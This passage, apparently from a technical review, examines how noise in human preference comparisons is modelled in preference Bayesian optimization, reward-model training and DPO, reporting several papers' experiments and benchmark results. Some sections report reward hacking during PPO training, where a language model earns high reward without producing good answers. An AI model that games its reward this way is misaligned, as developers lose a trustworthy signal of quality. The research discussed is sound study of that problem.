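Instead of estimating how noisy a comparison is, a search can let people decline to choose. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, build this into the probit model with a just-noticeable difference, a threshold $\delta$ below which a person perceives no difference. With a utility gap $\Delta$ in favor of A and a noise scale $s$, the probabilities are

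$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\delta}{s}\right), \qquad P(B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-\delta}{s}\right),$$

and the person says "no difference" the rest of the time.

In principle, this third answer can separate a small gap from a large noise. Suppose the threshold is 1 for every pair:

| Pair | Gap | Noise scale | A wins if forced to choose | A | No difference | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
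| Near-tie | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| Noisy | 2 | 4 | 69% | 60% | 17% | 23% |

Forced choices would look the same for both pairs, but the near-tie produces far more "no difference" answers. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the values that the inverse of $\Phi$ gives for the shares of A and B, then

$$s = \frac{-2\delta}{z_A + z_B}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{s\,(z_A - z_B)}{2}.$$

For the noisy pair, $z_A$ is 0.25 and $z_B$ is −0.75, which gives a noise scale of 4 and a gap of 2. The threshold provides the missing unit, as long as it is the same for every pair.

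In this model, noise makes "no difference" less common because it pushes people's impressions past the threshold. Real people may instead give that answer more often when their judgments are noisy. A chemist who knows nothing about two alcohols might well say "no difference". Under the model, that answer would imply that the alcohols are almost equally good.

Erarslan and colleagues fit one threshold and fix one noise level for all comparisons, so they do not use the third answer to estimate unequal noise. Their method is for products that are slow to make and soon spoil, so each new sample is compared only with the one before. The search picks the sample whose comparison should reveal most about the highest achievable utility. This favors utility gaps close to the threshold, because much smaller or larger gaps make the answer predictable.

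Erarslan and colleagues tested the method on seven standard functions, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and a simulated judge whose threshold was 0.04. Depending on the function, the judge would see no difference in 10% to 34% of random pairs. The table shows results after 30 steps for the three smooth functions, which they consider most like human preferences. EUBO is an established method that favors pairs whose better member has a high expected utility. Regret is the shortfall of the final recommendation, and ordering accuracy is the share of random pairs the model orders correctly.

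| Function | Regret: EUBO | Regret: no threshold | Regret: threshold | Ordering: EUBO | Ordering: no threshold | Ordering: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 69% | 82% | 90% |
| Six-hump | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| Bohachevsky | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 77% | 92% | 99% |

The threshold method had the best averages on all seven functions, and the differences were statistically significant on six. As in the anchor tests, though, the simulated judge followed the threshold method's own model. EUBO cannot process a "no difference" answer and received a coin flip instead, so part of its disadvantage comes from less informative answers.

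The advantage also depends on how often the judge reports no difference. When the judge always gave a definite answer, EUBO had lower regret on the two functions for which Erarslan and colleagues report this comparison. With 15% "no difference" answers, EUBO still had slightly lower regret on Branin (0.018 versus 0.020) and Six-hump (0.006 versus 0.008), although the threshold method ordered pairs much more accurately.

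Erarslan and colleagues also found that setting the fixed noise level to a quarter or four times its usual value hardly changed the regret. On Branin, for example, the three settings gave regrets of 0.022, 0.020 and 0.019. This agrees with the theory that a wrong noise scale does little harm if every comparison shares it, but they did not test noise that differs between comparisons here.

### Trials with people

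Erarslan and colleagues also tried their method in a food laboratory. Three operators, ranging from novice to expert, used an extruder to turn pea and hemp protein into a meat substitute. They adjusted the temperature, water feed and screw speed, and compared each sample with the previous one. The operators judged 15 preset samples and 15 that the search proposed. All three were satisfied with the final recommendation, and none preferred any of the one to four alternatives they then tried on their own.

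This shows that the method is practical, but the study did not compare it with another method. Each operator answered "the same" only two to four times, too few to estimate a threshold precisely. The instructions told operators to give this answer both when they could not tell two samples apart and when they considered them equally good. Erarslan and colleagues mention that operators, especially inexperienced ones, often cannot choose between samples that are bad in different ways. Such samples may differ in utility, but the model treats them as nearly equal.

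An earlier robotics project compared forced choices with an option to express doubt. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, found in a user study that their method needed fewer questions than methods that force a choice, with nearly the same accuracy. It assumes that people are unsure when two options have similar costs, where a cost is the opposite of a utility. In the model that Holladay and colleagues used, the weight of an unsure answer is proportional to

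$$e^{-(\text{cost gap})^2/\varepsilon^2}.$$

The weight falls to 37% of its maximum when the gap equals $\varepsilon$, and to 2% when the gap equals $2\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ varies from person to person, the method uses several possible values. It stops asking questions once it has identified the person's costs, even if it has not identified which $\varepsilon$ fits.

To check accuracy, Holladay and colleagues needed a task with known answers, so they asked people which of two lines was longer. This task suits their assumption very well, because someone who can see both lines is unlikely to be unsure unless the lengths are similar. The result may not apply to a chemist comparing unfamiliar molecules, who may be unsure even when one is much better.

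Robot studies have also asked people how easy the questions were. In Bıyık and colleagues' tests, which included a physical robot, users found the questions chosen for information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal. *CRED* (2026) had 25 people choose between robot movements and rate how much they agreed that choosing was easy. Such ratings help compare methods, but a rating of a whole set of questions cannot determine the noise scale of any one answer.

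The wording of the unsure option may matter more. Holladay and colleagues considered labeling it "About Equal" or "I am not sure", and chose "About Equal" for the comparison with forced choices. A search that offered both could treat "about equal" as evidence of a small gap and "not sure" as evidence of a noisy comparison.

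## Training experiments: reward models

Developers who train reward models usually work from a fixed set of comparisons, rather than asking new questions as in a design search. Many of these comparisons come with a strength grade or several votes, and since 2023 a number of teams have tried to use this information. They mostly judge the resulting model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of response pairs in which it gives the better response the higher reward. The benchmark they use most, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

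Accuracy depends only on which of two rewards is higher, so it doesn't measure whether a model gets the size of the gap right. To show that variable noise helps, an experiment needs to compare it with constant noise, using the same language model and training data.

### Margins and weights

Meta introduced margins in 2023 with the reward models for Llama 2, its family of open language models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a noise scale of 1, a gap of 3 means 95% of people would choose the better response. Using a margin therefore means taking a strong grade as a sign of a large utility gap, without changing the noise scale.

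A year later, Wang and colleagues compared plain, margin and weighted Bradley-Terry losses on the same 6,766 comparisons, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They ran each loss from two starting points. One was the ordinary language model, and the other was a reward model that they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows the RewardBench scores:

| Loss | From the language model | From the helpfulness model |
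|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model scored 93.0 on its own, and only training with the weighted loss improved on that. With the plain loss, starting from the helpfulness model instead of the ordinary language model raised the score by 1.2 points, the same gain that weighting gave when training started from the ordinary model.

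Wang and colleagues argue that margins penalize the model even when it has the order right. If annotators call a response "much better" and the model's gap is 1 in its favor, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. But training follows the pull of the loss rather than its size, and the two pulls are nearly equal at that gap. The table compares them for a "much better" pair:

| Current gap | Plain | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
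|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Weighting mainly puts more effort into strong preferences that the model gets wrong, while a margin also keeps widening gaps that are already large.

They also argue that annotators make more mistakes when the preference is slight, so weighting slight preferences less reduces the influence of mistakes. This is plausible, but the scores don't isolate it, because weighting would also help if the model simply learned more about what people value from pairs with large differences. Other runs show more directly that disputed labels do harm. When Wang and colleagues put back the 10% of pairs on which annotators differed most, the best score in the table fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every vote instead of the three most similar ones, it fell to 92.3.

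The gain from weighting is small enough to treat with some caution. Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. They also retrained the best model after removing 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, and it scored 93.3 instead of 93.7, so a few tenths of a point may mean little. All three losses use a noise scale of 1, so the experiment compares ways of using strength under constant noise and doesn't test whether the noise scale should vary.

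### A mean and a spread for each response

Other reward models output two numbers for each response. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, assume that the reward of a response follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of choosing A is then the average Bradley-Terry probability over all the rewards the two responses might have:

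$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Lambda(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2\big).$$

This average has no simple formula, so it is estimated by drawing random values of $z$. The spread acts as extra noise on top of the usual noise scale of 1. With no spread, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning. With a combined spread of 3, the gap must be about 2.1 to give A the same chance.

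The training data record only which response was chosen, so the model has to infer the spread from which comparisons it predicts correctly. A smaller spread lowers the loss when the chosen response has the higher mean, and a larger spread lowers it when the rejected response does. The model therefore learns larger spreads for responses whose comparisons it keeps getting wrong. Those errors could come from careless annotators, differences in taste, or text that the model can't evaluate well.

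Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained their variable-noise model and a plain Bradley-Terry model, which assumes constant noise, on the same four datasets, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaged over the four RewardBench categories, accuracy was 79.8% for the variable-noise model and 78.2% for the plain one. An ensemble that averages the rewards of five plain models reached 80.3%, so modeling variable noise is not the only way to get a gain of this size, though the ensemble requires five models instead of one.

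To measure how uncertain a reward is, they don't use the spread directly. They calculate how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of many other responses. For two responses with the same spread $\sigma$, the overlap is

$$e^{-(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2/8\sigma^2}.$$

If two reward distributions each have a spread of 1, their overlap is 0.97 when their means differ by 0.5 and 0.14 when they differ by 4. High overlap can therefore reflect a small gap between the means rather than large noise. As a result, a response of average quality can count as more uncertain than an excellent one with the same spread, because many other responses have rewards close to that of the average one.

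The same problem affects their test with corrupted labels. As they reversed more of the training labels, the measured uncertainty rose until about half were reversed, then fell. But with half the labels reversed, even a constant-noise model would learn gaps close to zero. That alone would increase the overlap, so the test doesn't show that the model learned larger spreads. In another test, the uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat. This suggests that it also reflects the model's unfamiliarity with the material, which is different from noise in people's answers.

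In reinforcement learning, a language model can learn to produce responses that get high rewards without being good, which is called reward hacking. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a small language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They held back half of the preference data to train a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. With the plain reward model, the stand-in reward began to collapse after about 1,500 steps. With their reward model, it rose for longer, reached a higher peak, and held up until about 3,000 steps.

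This comparison changes two things, because the method also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. The delay might come from the penalty, from better estimates of the mean reward, or from both. A run with the new reward model but no penalty would show how much the variable noise contributes. The penalty can also be too small when a flawed response gets a reward far above all others. That response's reward distribution overlaps with few others, so the penalty is small unless the distribution is also wide.

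### Two quality thresholds on four datasets

Fang and colleagues tested their two-threshold method on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes come from people in the first three datasets and from ten existing reward models in PersonalLLM. The threshold labels came from Skywork, an existing reward model, and from two versions of the DeepSeek-V4 language model acting as judges.

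Their baselines include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of votes for each response, which has constant noise, and a Gaussian model that has a spread but no threshold labels. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for their smallest language model on all four datasets and their largest on two:

| Model size and data | Constant noise | Spread only | Skywork thresholds | DeepSeek Pro thresholds | DeepSeek Flash thresholds |
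|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

Comparing the second and third columns is a fair test of variable noise, since the models differ only in form. Adding a spread raised accuracy in three rows and lowered it in three. This agrees with the theory that comparisons alone don't determine the spread.

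Adding thresholds usually helped, but the gain varied widely. The largest gain, 22 points, was over a baseline that did worse than guessing. The same small model reached 58.6% when Fang and colleagues trained it on majority votes instead of vote shares. On PPE-P, a second benchmark based on human preferences, the best threshold version beat the constant-noise model by only 0.1 to 1.4 points in these six settings.

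The threshold labels also give the model information that the baselines don't get. Skywork by itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above every model in the table. The labels mark the responses in Skywork's top and bottom quarters, so when two responses to a prompt fall on different sides of a threshold, the labels show which one Skywork scored higher. A model with constant noise could also learn from this information.

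Fang and colleagues' comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the variable spread and how much from a stronger scorer's opinions, because they don't include a constant-noise model trained on the same votes and threshold labels. Training one, with a single fixed spread for every response, would be simple and would settle the question. The gain isn't just from imitating the scorer. DeepSeek Flash scores 81.7% by itself, while the larger model trained with its labels on MultiPref reached 83.1%, though that model also learned from the human votes.

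In tests with the smallest model, the method beat nearly all the baselines with only half of the threshold labels. In a separate simulation, it still outperformed the spread-only model when Fang and colleagues randomly changed up to 40% of the threshold labels. Developers might therefore need only a modest number of imperfect quality labels from people, although these tests don't measure how consistently people would apply the thresholds.

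Fang and colleagues then used the reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model's answers. In one test, the language model wrote up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and the reward model picked one. UltraRM, a larger reward model, scored the chosen answers in place of human judges. The versions with thresholds picked better answers than the baselines. They also held up better during PPO training, where the spread-only model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes soon deteriorated through reward hacking. The Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares did not.

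The spread was useful when the reward model picked answers cautiously. Instead of the mean reward $r$, Fang and colleagues tried a low percentile of the reward distribution,

$$r + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,s,$$

where $q$ is the percentile as a fraction. At the 25th percentile, an answer with a mean of 2 and a spread of 2 scores 0.65, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5 scores 1.16 and wins. Lower percentiles led to better choices on average. This is good evidence that the learned spread contains useful information, but it needn't be information about human noise. The highest of 64 estimated rewards is often an overestimate, and avoiding answers that the model finds hard to score would help even if people judged all of them equally reliably.

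### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The model takes these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word, so it needs no new output layer. If $p_A(i)$ and $p_B(j)$ are the probabilities of each rating, the chance that A wins is

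$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j).$$

The noise can vary because some responses get a narrow range of ratings and others a wide one. The distribution can have two peaks, as when some people love an answer and others dislike it. Suppose response A gets a 7 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%, while response B always gets a 6. A wins 60% of the time, but its average rating is only 5.4. The model uses the average as the final reward, so it would rank B higher even though most people choose A.

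The formula handles near-ties awkwardly. If the model is certain that both responses deserve a 6, neither can be rated higher than the other, so the formula gives each no chance of winning. To give two equally good responses an even chance, the model has to spread out the ratings of at least one. A wide distribution may therefore mean that people disagree about a response, or only that the response is about as good as the one it was compared with.

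The paper compares this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter language model. Bradley-Terry scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower on every benchmark. Bradley-Terry assumes constant noise, so the comparison is direct, but the new loss also uses the language model's existing knowledge of ratings, so the variable spread may not explain the whole difference.

A second experiment, on role-playing conversations, adds a margin for comparison. The scores below average the accuracy on pairs with three measures of how well each model finds the best and worst of several responses:

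| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Rating distribution | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Rating distribution and quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Adding a margin while keeping the noise constant gave nearly as much gain as using the rating distribution. With general data added, the margin scored higher than the rating distribution on pairs alone, at 75.3% against 74.4%.

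The quality labels in the last row mark responses as good, normal or bad, and training moves the responses' ratings toward 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. The labels serve much the same purpose as Fang and colleagues' two thresholds and, like the thresholds, improved the results more than variable noise alone did. The gains were less consistent on general benchmarks, where an AI system produced the labels and people made only simple corrections. There, quality labels changed the overall score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points.

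### Grades as ordered categories

Afsharrad and colleagues apply a standard statistical method, ordinal regression, to preference strength. A developer who uses margins has to decide in advance how large a gap "much better" stands for. In ordinal regression, the model learns the boundaries between grades from the data. If $\zeta_k$ is the boundary above which people give grade $k$ or a stronger one, then

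$$P(\text{grade } k \text{ or stronger}) = \Lambda(\Delta - \zeta_k).$$

Suppose the boundaries for calling response A "slightly better", "better" and "much better" than response B are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative boundaries for B. When A is better by 2, about 27% of people call it much better, 35% better and 20% slightly better. Another 11% call the responses about equal, and 8% prefer B.

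This model treats strength as a measurement of the gap, with a noise scale of 1 for every comparison. The data may not determine even that single noise level. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in the correct grade, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up all the rewards and boundaries by the same factor, which is equivalent to shrinking the noise. They prevent this by penalizing large boundaries, so the penalty partly determines how noisy the annotators appear to be.

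They trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench and a second benchmark, RM-Bench. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weights | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels based on the grade | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, same boundaries in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% |
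| Ordinal, separate boundaries for each direction | 75.1% | 60.1% |

The symmetric ordinal model had the best averages, but it won only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. Weights beat margins in five of six cases on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench, so the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for weighting may not hold generally.

The last two rows give a reason to be cautious about small differences. The model with separate boundaries has only a few more parameters than the symmetric model and can reproduce it exactly by learning matching boundaries, yet it did more than 3 points worse on both benchmarks. This suggests that the details of training matter about as much as the choice of loss.

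Afsharrad and colleagues include plain Bradley-Terry in only one comparison, which uses Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench and plain Bradley-Terry made 433. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.50 units of reward, compared with 3.83 for Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this difference as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

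The lower error count is meaningful, but the severity figures are hard to interpret because the two models may scale their rewards differently. Doubling all of a model's rewards would double the size of its errors without changing any ranking. The ordinal model's penalty on boundaries discourages large rewards, and the plain model has no similar constraint. All the models also trained for eight passes through the data, whereas Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models overfit HelpSteer2's preferences after one. A fairer measure would divide each model's average error by its average reward gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

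The ordinal model was better at predicting grades. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted grade boundaries to already trained margin, weighted and soft-label models, the best of which reached 16% and 49%. But exact grades don't seem to matter much for choosing the better response. RewardBench accuracy was 84% with the original labels and between 81% and 85% with labels changed by one grade, even when every label was changed.

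Ordinal regression could also help to measure unequal noise if the noise scale were allowed to vary. Suppose "much better" starts at a gap of 3, and compare two pairs in which 62% of people prefer A:

| Pair | True gap | Noise scale | "A is much better" | "B is much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.5 | 1 | 8% | 3% |
| Noisy | 2 | 4 | 44% | 22% |

Collecting several graded votes on each pair would distinguish the noisy pair from the near-tie, because the noisy pair gets strong grades in both directions and the near-tie gets very few strong grades. The boundaries between grades serve the same purpose as Fang and colleagues' quality thresholds, except that people apply them to pairs. However, two groups with firm but opposite tastes would also produce strong grades in both directions. The released HelpSteer data are unsuitable for this because NVIDIA's filter removed every case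 with "much better" votes in both directions.

### Uncertainty about the reward itself

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's scores. Some train an ensemble of small networks on top of one language model and measure how much their rewards differ. Others use Bayesian methods to calculate a range of plausible values for some of the model's parameters. The study doesn't test models that learn a mean and spread. All its methods assume the Bradley-Terry model with constant noise, so it doesn't compare constant with variable noise.

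The uncertainty it measures shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the noise in people's choices. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of comparisons in which people split evenly between short and long answers to simple questions. It can then estimate with very little uncertainty that the reward gap is close to zero, although the next person's choice is still unpredictable.

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the ranges around the two rewards don't overlap. If one response has a reward of 2 ± 0.5 and another 1 ± 0.3, the prediction that the first is better counts as confident. If the rewards are 2 ± 0.8 and 1 ± 0.5, it doesn't, because the ranges overlap. The study's main score goes up when confident predictions are right and down when they are wrong.

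Its main finding is that performance depended most on the language model's size and starting point. In particular, most earlier studies began with general-purpose language models and could have done better by starting from ones already tuned as reward models. The starting point also mattered in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A difference of a few points between two studies that use different language models is therefore weak evidence about their methods of handling noise.

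### A separate noise level for each annotator

Some models give each annotator their own precision, or inverse noise scale, often called the annotator's rationality. Liu and colleagues predict it from characteristics such as age, but a developer who knows who gave each answer could estimate it separately for each person. Setting every precision to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so it is easy to set up a constant-noise baseline.

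Annotator noise is much easier to estimate than the noise of a single pair, because each person judges many pairs. In MultiPref, 227 people gave about 40,000 judgments, or roughly 176 each. If an annotator's precision is 1 and every pair has a known gap of 1, the standard error of the precision estimated from that many answers is about 0.17, small enough to tell the annotator apart from someone twice as precise. In practice the error would be larger, because the developer also has to estimate the gaps.

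Accounting for each annotator's noise can change which response the model ranks higher. Suppose one annotator with a noise scale of 0.5 chooses A, three with a noise scale of 2 choose B, and the true gap between the responses is 1 in one direction or the other. The precise annotator is right 88% of the time and each of the others 62% of the time. In log-odds, the vote for A counts for 2 and the three votes for B total 1.5, so A is more likely to be better, with a probability of 62%. A constant-noise model would rank B higher because it has more votes. With many votes from both kinds of annotator, the two models would agree on the winner, so modeling annotator-level noise should help most when each pair has only a few votes, as is usual in reward-model data.

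The model may wrongly treat unusual taste as unreliability. Suppose the shared reward favors longer answers by 1 unit, but one annotator chooses the shorter answer 90% of the time. The precision that best fits these choices is −2.2. If the model allows only positive values, the estimate will move toward zero and the annotator's choices will have almost no influence, even though they are highly consistent.

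## Training experiments: language models trained directly on comparisons

DPO trains the language model itself on comparisons, so changing the noise scale directly changes what the model learns to write. As before, the reward gap is $\beta$ times the log-probability gap $A$ between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model. With a noise scale $q(x)$ for prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log\Lambda\!\left(\frac{\beta A}{q(x)}\right).$$

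This is ordinary DPO with $\beta/q(x)$ in place of $\beta$. Machine-learning researchers call a divisor like $q(x)$ a temperature, so a noise scale that varies between prompts gives each prompt its own temperature.

Khorasani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If people choose one response 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), training would eventually settle at a log-probability gap of 20 with a noise scale of 1, and at 40 with a noise scale of 2. Training stops long before that. Their main models went through 150 updates of 128 comparisons each, about half of the 36,299 comparisons in their HelpSteer3 training data. With so little training, the initial pull on the gap matters most, and doubling the noise scale cuts that pull by at least half, so a prompt with a large noise scale mostly counts for less.

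They also subtract a margin of 1, 2 or 3 for the three grades of preference strength. A larger noise scale raises the gap needed to exceed the margin only if the loss divides the gap by the noise scale before subtracting the margin.

### Fitting the scale in advance

To fit and use the small network that predicts each prompt's noise scale, Khorasani and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary language models with margins and a constant noise scale, each on four of the groups.
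2. Calculate the reward gap for every comparison with the auxiliary model that did not train on its prompt. A model that had already trained on a comparison might fit it too well and make it look cleaner than it is.
3. Train the network to choose noise scales that lower the loss on these gaps, while keeping every scale between 0.5 and 2 and their geometric mean at 1.
4. Freeze the network and train the final language model with its noise scales.

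The third step raises the noise scale where the auxiliary models fall short of the margin. If the reward gap is 1 below the margin, the loss is 1.31 with a noise scale of 1 and 0.97 with a noise scale of 2. If the gap is 1 above the margin, a smaller noise scale lowers the loss instead.

This rule can conflict with the idea that strong preferences are more reliable. Suppose the auxiliary models give two comparisons the same reward gap of 1.5, but annotators called one preference slight and the other strong. The gap is above the slight preference's margin of 1, which favors a smaller noise scale, but below the strong preference's margin of 3, which favors a larger one.

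### What the learned scale added

Khorasani and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama model on HelpSteer3. The Skywork reward model compared their answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO, and ties counted as half a win. In a separate test, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared the larger models' answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, with a correction for length. Some versions also use length normalization, which divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

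| Method | 1B, wins over DPO | 8B, wins over DPO | 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50% | 50% | 16.39% |
| Margins, constant scale | 50.62% | 54.75% | 15.72% |
| Margins, learned scale, divide first | 56.94% | 53.31% | 15.80% |
| Margins, learned scale, subtract first | 55.88% | 55.81% | 16.98% |
| Length-normalized, constant scale | not reported | 56.56% | 17.83% |
| Length-normalized, learned scale | 61.50% | 65.31% | 21.62% |

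The last two rows are the best test of the learned scale, because both methods use length normalization and subtract the same margins. The learned scale raised the win rate against DPO from 56.56% to 65.31% on 800 prompts. When Skywork compared the two 8B models directly, the one with the learned scale won 57.69% of the time (95% confidence interval: 54.31% to 61.00%).

The benefit was less consistent without length normalization. The learned scale added five or six points for the small model. For the 8B model, it added one point when the loss subtracted the margin before dividing, but lowered the score by more than a point when the loss divided first. The subtract-first 8B model used noise scales from 1B auxiliary models, which may have hurt its performance. Neither order was clearly better overall.

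All the models in the table come from a single training seed, and the confidence interval reflects only the choice of test prompts. Khorasani and colleagues trained three earlier versions of their method with two seeds each. Between seeds, these versions' win rates over DPO changed by less than a point, but their average reward advantage at least doubled. Both judges are AI systems, so the results don't show that people would prefer the answers. The method also needs much more computation, since the five auxiliary 8B models took 1,133 updates in total, on top of the final model's 150.

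### Why learning everything at once failed

Learning the noise scale and the language model together would take less compute. Khorasani and colleagues tried this in an early experiment, capping the noise scale at 2 but not fixing its average. The learned scales clustered near the cap, with a mean of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 0.015.

Most reward gaps were still below their margins, so the network could lower the loss on nearly every prompt by raising its noise scale. A noise scale of 2 on every prompt has the same effect as halving $\beta$ and all the margins, and doesn't show which prompts are noisier. The resulting model won 52.6% of comparisons against one with a noise scale of 1, which could easily be chance.

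Fixing the geometric mean of the scales at 1 prevents this, because the network can then raise some scales only by lowering others. Later versions that learned everything together under this constraint beat DPO on 52% to 53% of the 800 prompts, while those that fitted one shared network in advance beat it on 55% to 57%. The constraint mattered little when the scale came from separate auxiliary models. Removing it from the length-normalized 8B method changed the win rate from 65.31% to 65.38%.

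### What the learned scale measures

Response length can look like noise because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose two prompts both have a margin of 1, and the auxiliary models' reward gap is also 1 when responses are of average length. All responses to the first prompt are of average length. For the second prompt, half the pairs are 50% shorter and half are 50% longer, so their gaps are 0.5 and 1.5. Raising the second prompt's noise scale from 1 to 2 lowers its average loss from 0.724 to 0.701, while the first prompt's loss stays at 0.693 whatever its scale. The network will therefore give the second prompt a larger noise scale, even if people judge both equally reliably. Dividing each log-probability by the response's number of tokens makes all the gaps equal to 1 and removes the difference between the prompts.

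Length normalization removes only errors caused by response length. An auxiliary model may also fall short of the margin because it knows little about the subject, or because the margin assigned to a grade is larger than the difference annotators meant by it. In all these cases, reducing the prompt's influence may improve the final model without measuring human noise.

In another experiment, Khorasani and colleagues trained a network to predict how widely annotators' votes on a pair were spread, and used its predictions to set noise scales. The correlation between predicted and actual spread was only 0.015 on prompts held out from training. Yet the best model trained with these scales beat DPO on 56.0% of 400 prompts, compared with 50.5% for a model with margins and a constant scale. Accurate predictions of disagreement therefore can't explain much of the gain. The votes were a poor target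 anyway, since NVIDIA had removed those that disagreed most.

A simple further test would be to shuffle the main method's learned scales among the prompts and retrain. If the improvement remained, it could not come from identifying the noisy prompts.

### A scale that grows with the preference

An earlier method also gives comparisons their own scales, but in the opposite direction. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use the loss

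$$-\tau\log\Lambda\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)+\rho\,\tau,$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's reward gap, $\tau$ is a scale for that one comparison, and $\rho$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Training sets each $\tau$ to the value that minimizes the loss, within fixed bounds.

Although $\tau$ divides the gap like a noise scale, it is large for clear preferences and small for ambiguous ones. In the earlier example, 88% of people preferred X to the reference response and 68% preferred Y, although Y was better. With $\rho=-0.4$ and bounds of 0.1 and 5, the method would give X a scale of 5 and a score of 10, and Y a scale of 0.1 and a score of 0.075, while the true gaps were 1 and 1.5. Hong and colleagues deliberately treat an even split as a sign of a weak preference, so their method exaggerates the error when noise causes the split.

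When each pair has a single label, $\tau$ depends only on the model's current reward gap. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $\tau$ to zero shows that, between the bounds, the best $\tau$ is proportional to the size of the gap. With $\rho=-0.4$, it is the gap divided by about 1.84. The pull on a correctly ordered pair is then 0.14 at a gap of either 1 or 8. In the ordinary loss, it falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.0003 at a gap of 8. The method therefore keeps widening gaps that are already large, even though it has no outside measure of confidence.

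In a dialogue test with Claude 2 as judge, a variant of this method beat the starting model 56.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for DPO. On a summarization dataset, the learned scales rose with annotators' confidence scores, but Hong and colleagues interpret those scores as preference strength. In a simulated robot task, the scales rose with the true reward difference. The summarization and robot results both suggest that $\tau$ increases with the size of the preference.

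### Flipped labels and noisy comparisons

Some methods assume instead that annotators have a preference but that the recorded label is sometimes the reverse, for example because someone clicked the wrong button. If $p$ is the probability of preferring A and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, the recorded label favors A with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

However large the utility gap, this probability cannot exceed $1-\varepsilon$ if the flip rate is below one half. A large noise scale has no such cap. The table shows how often the recorded label favors the better option:

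| Utility gap | Noise scale 1 | Noise scale 2 | Noise scale 1 and 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 64% |
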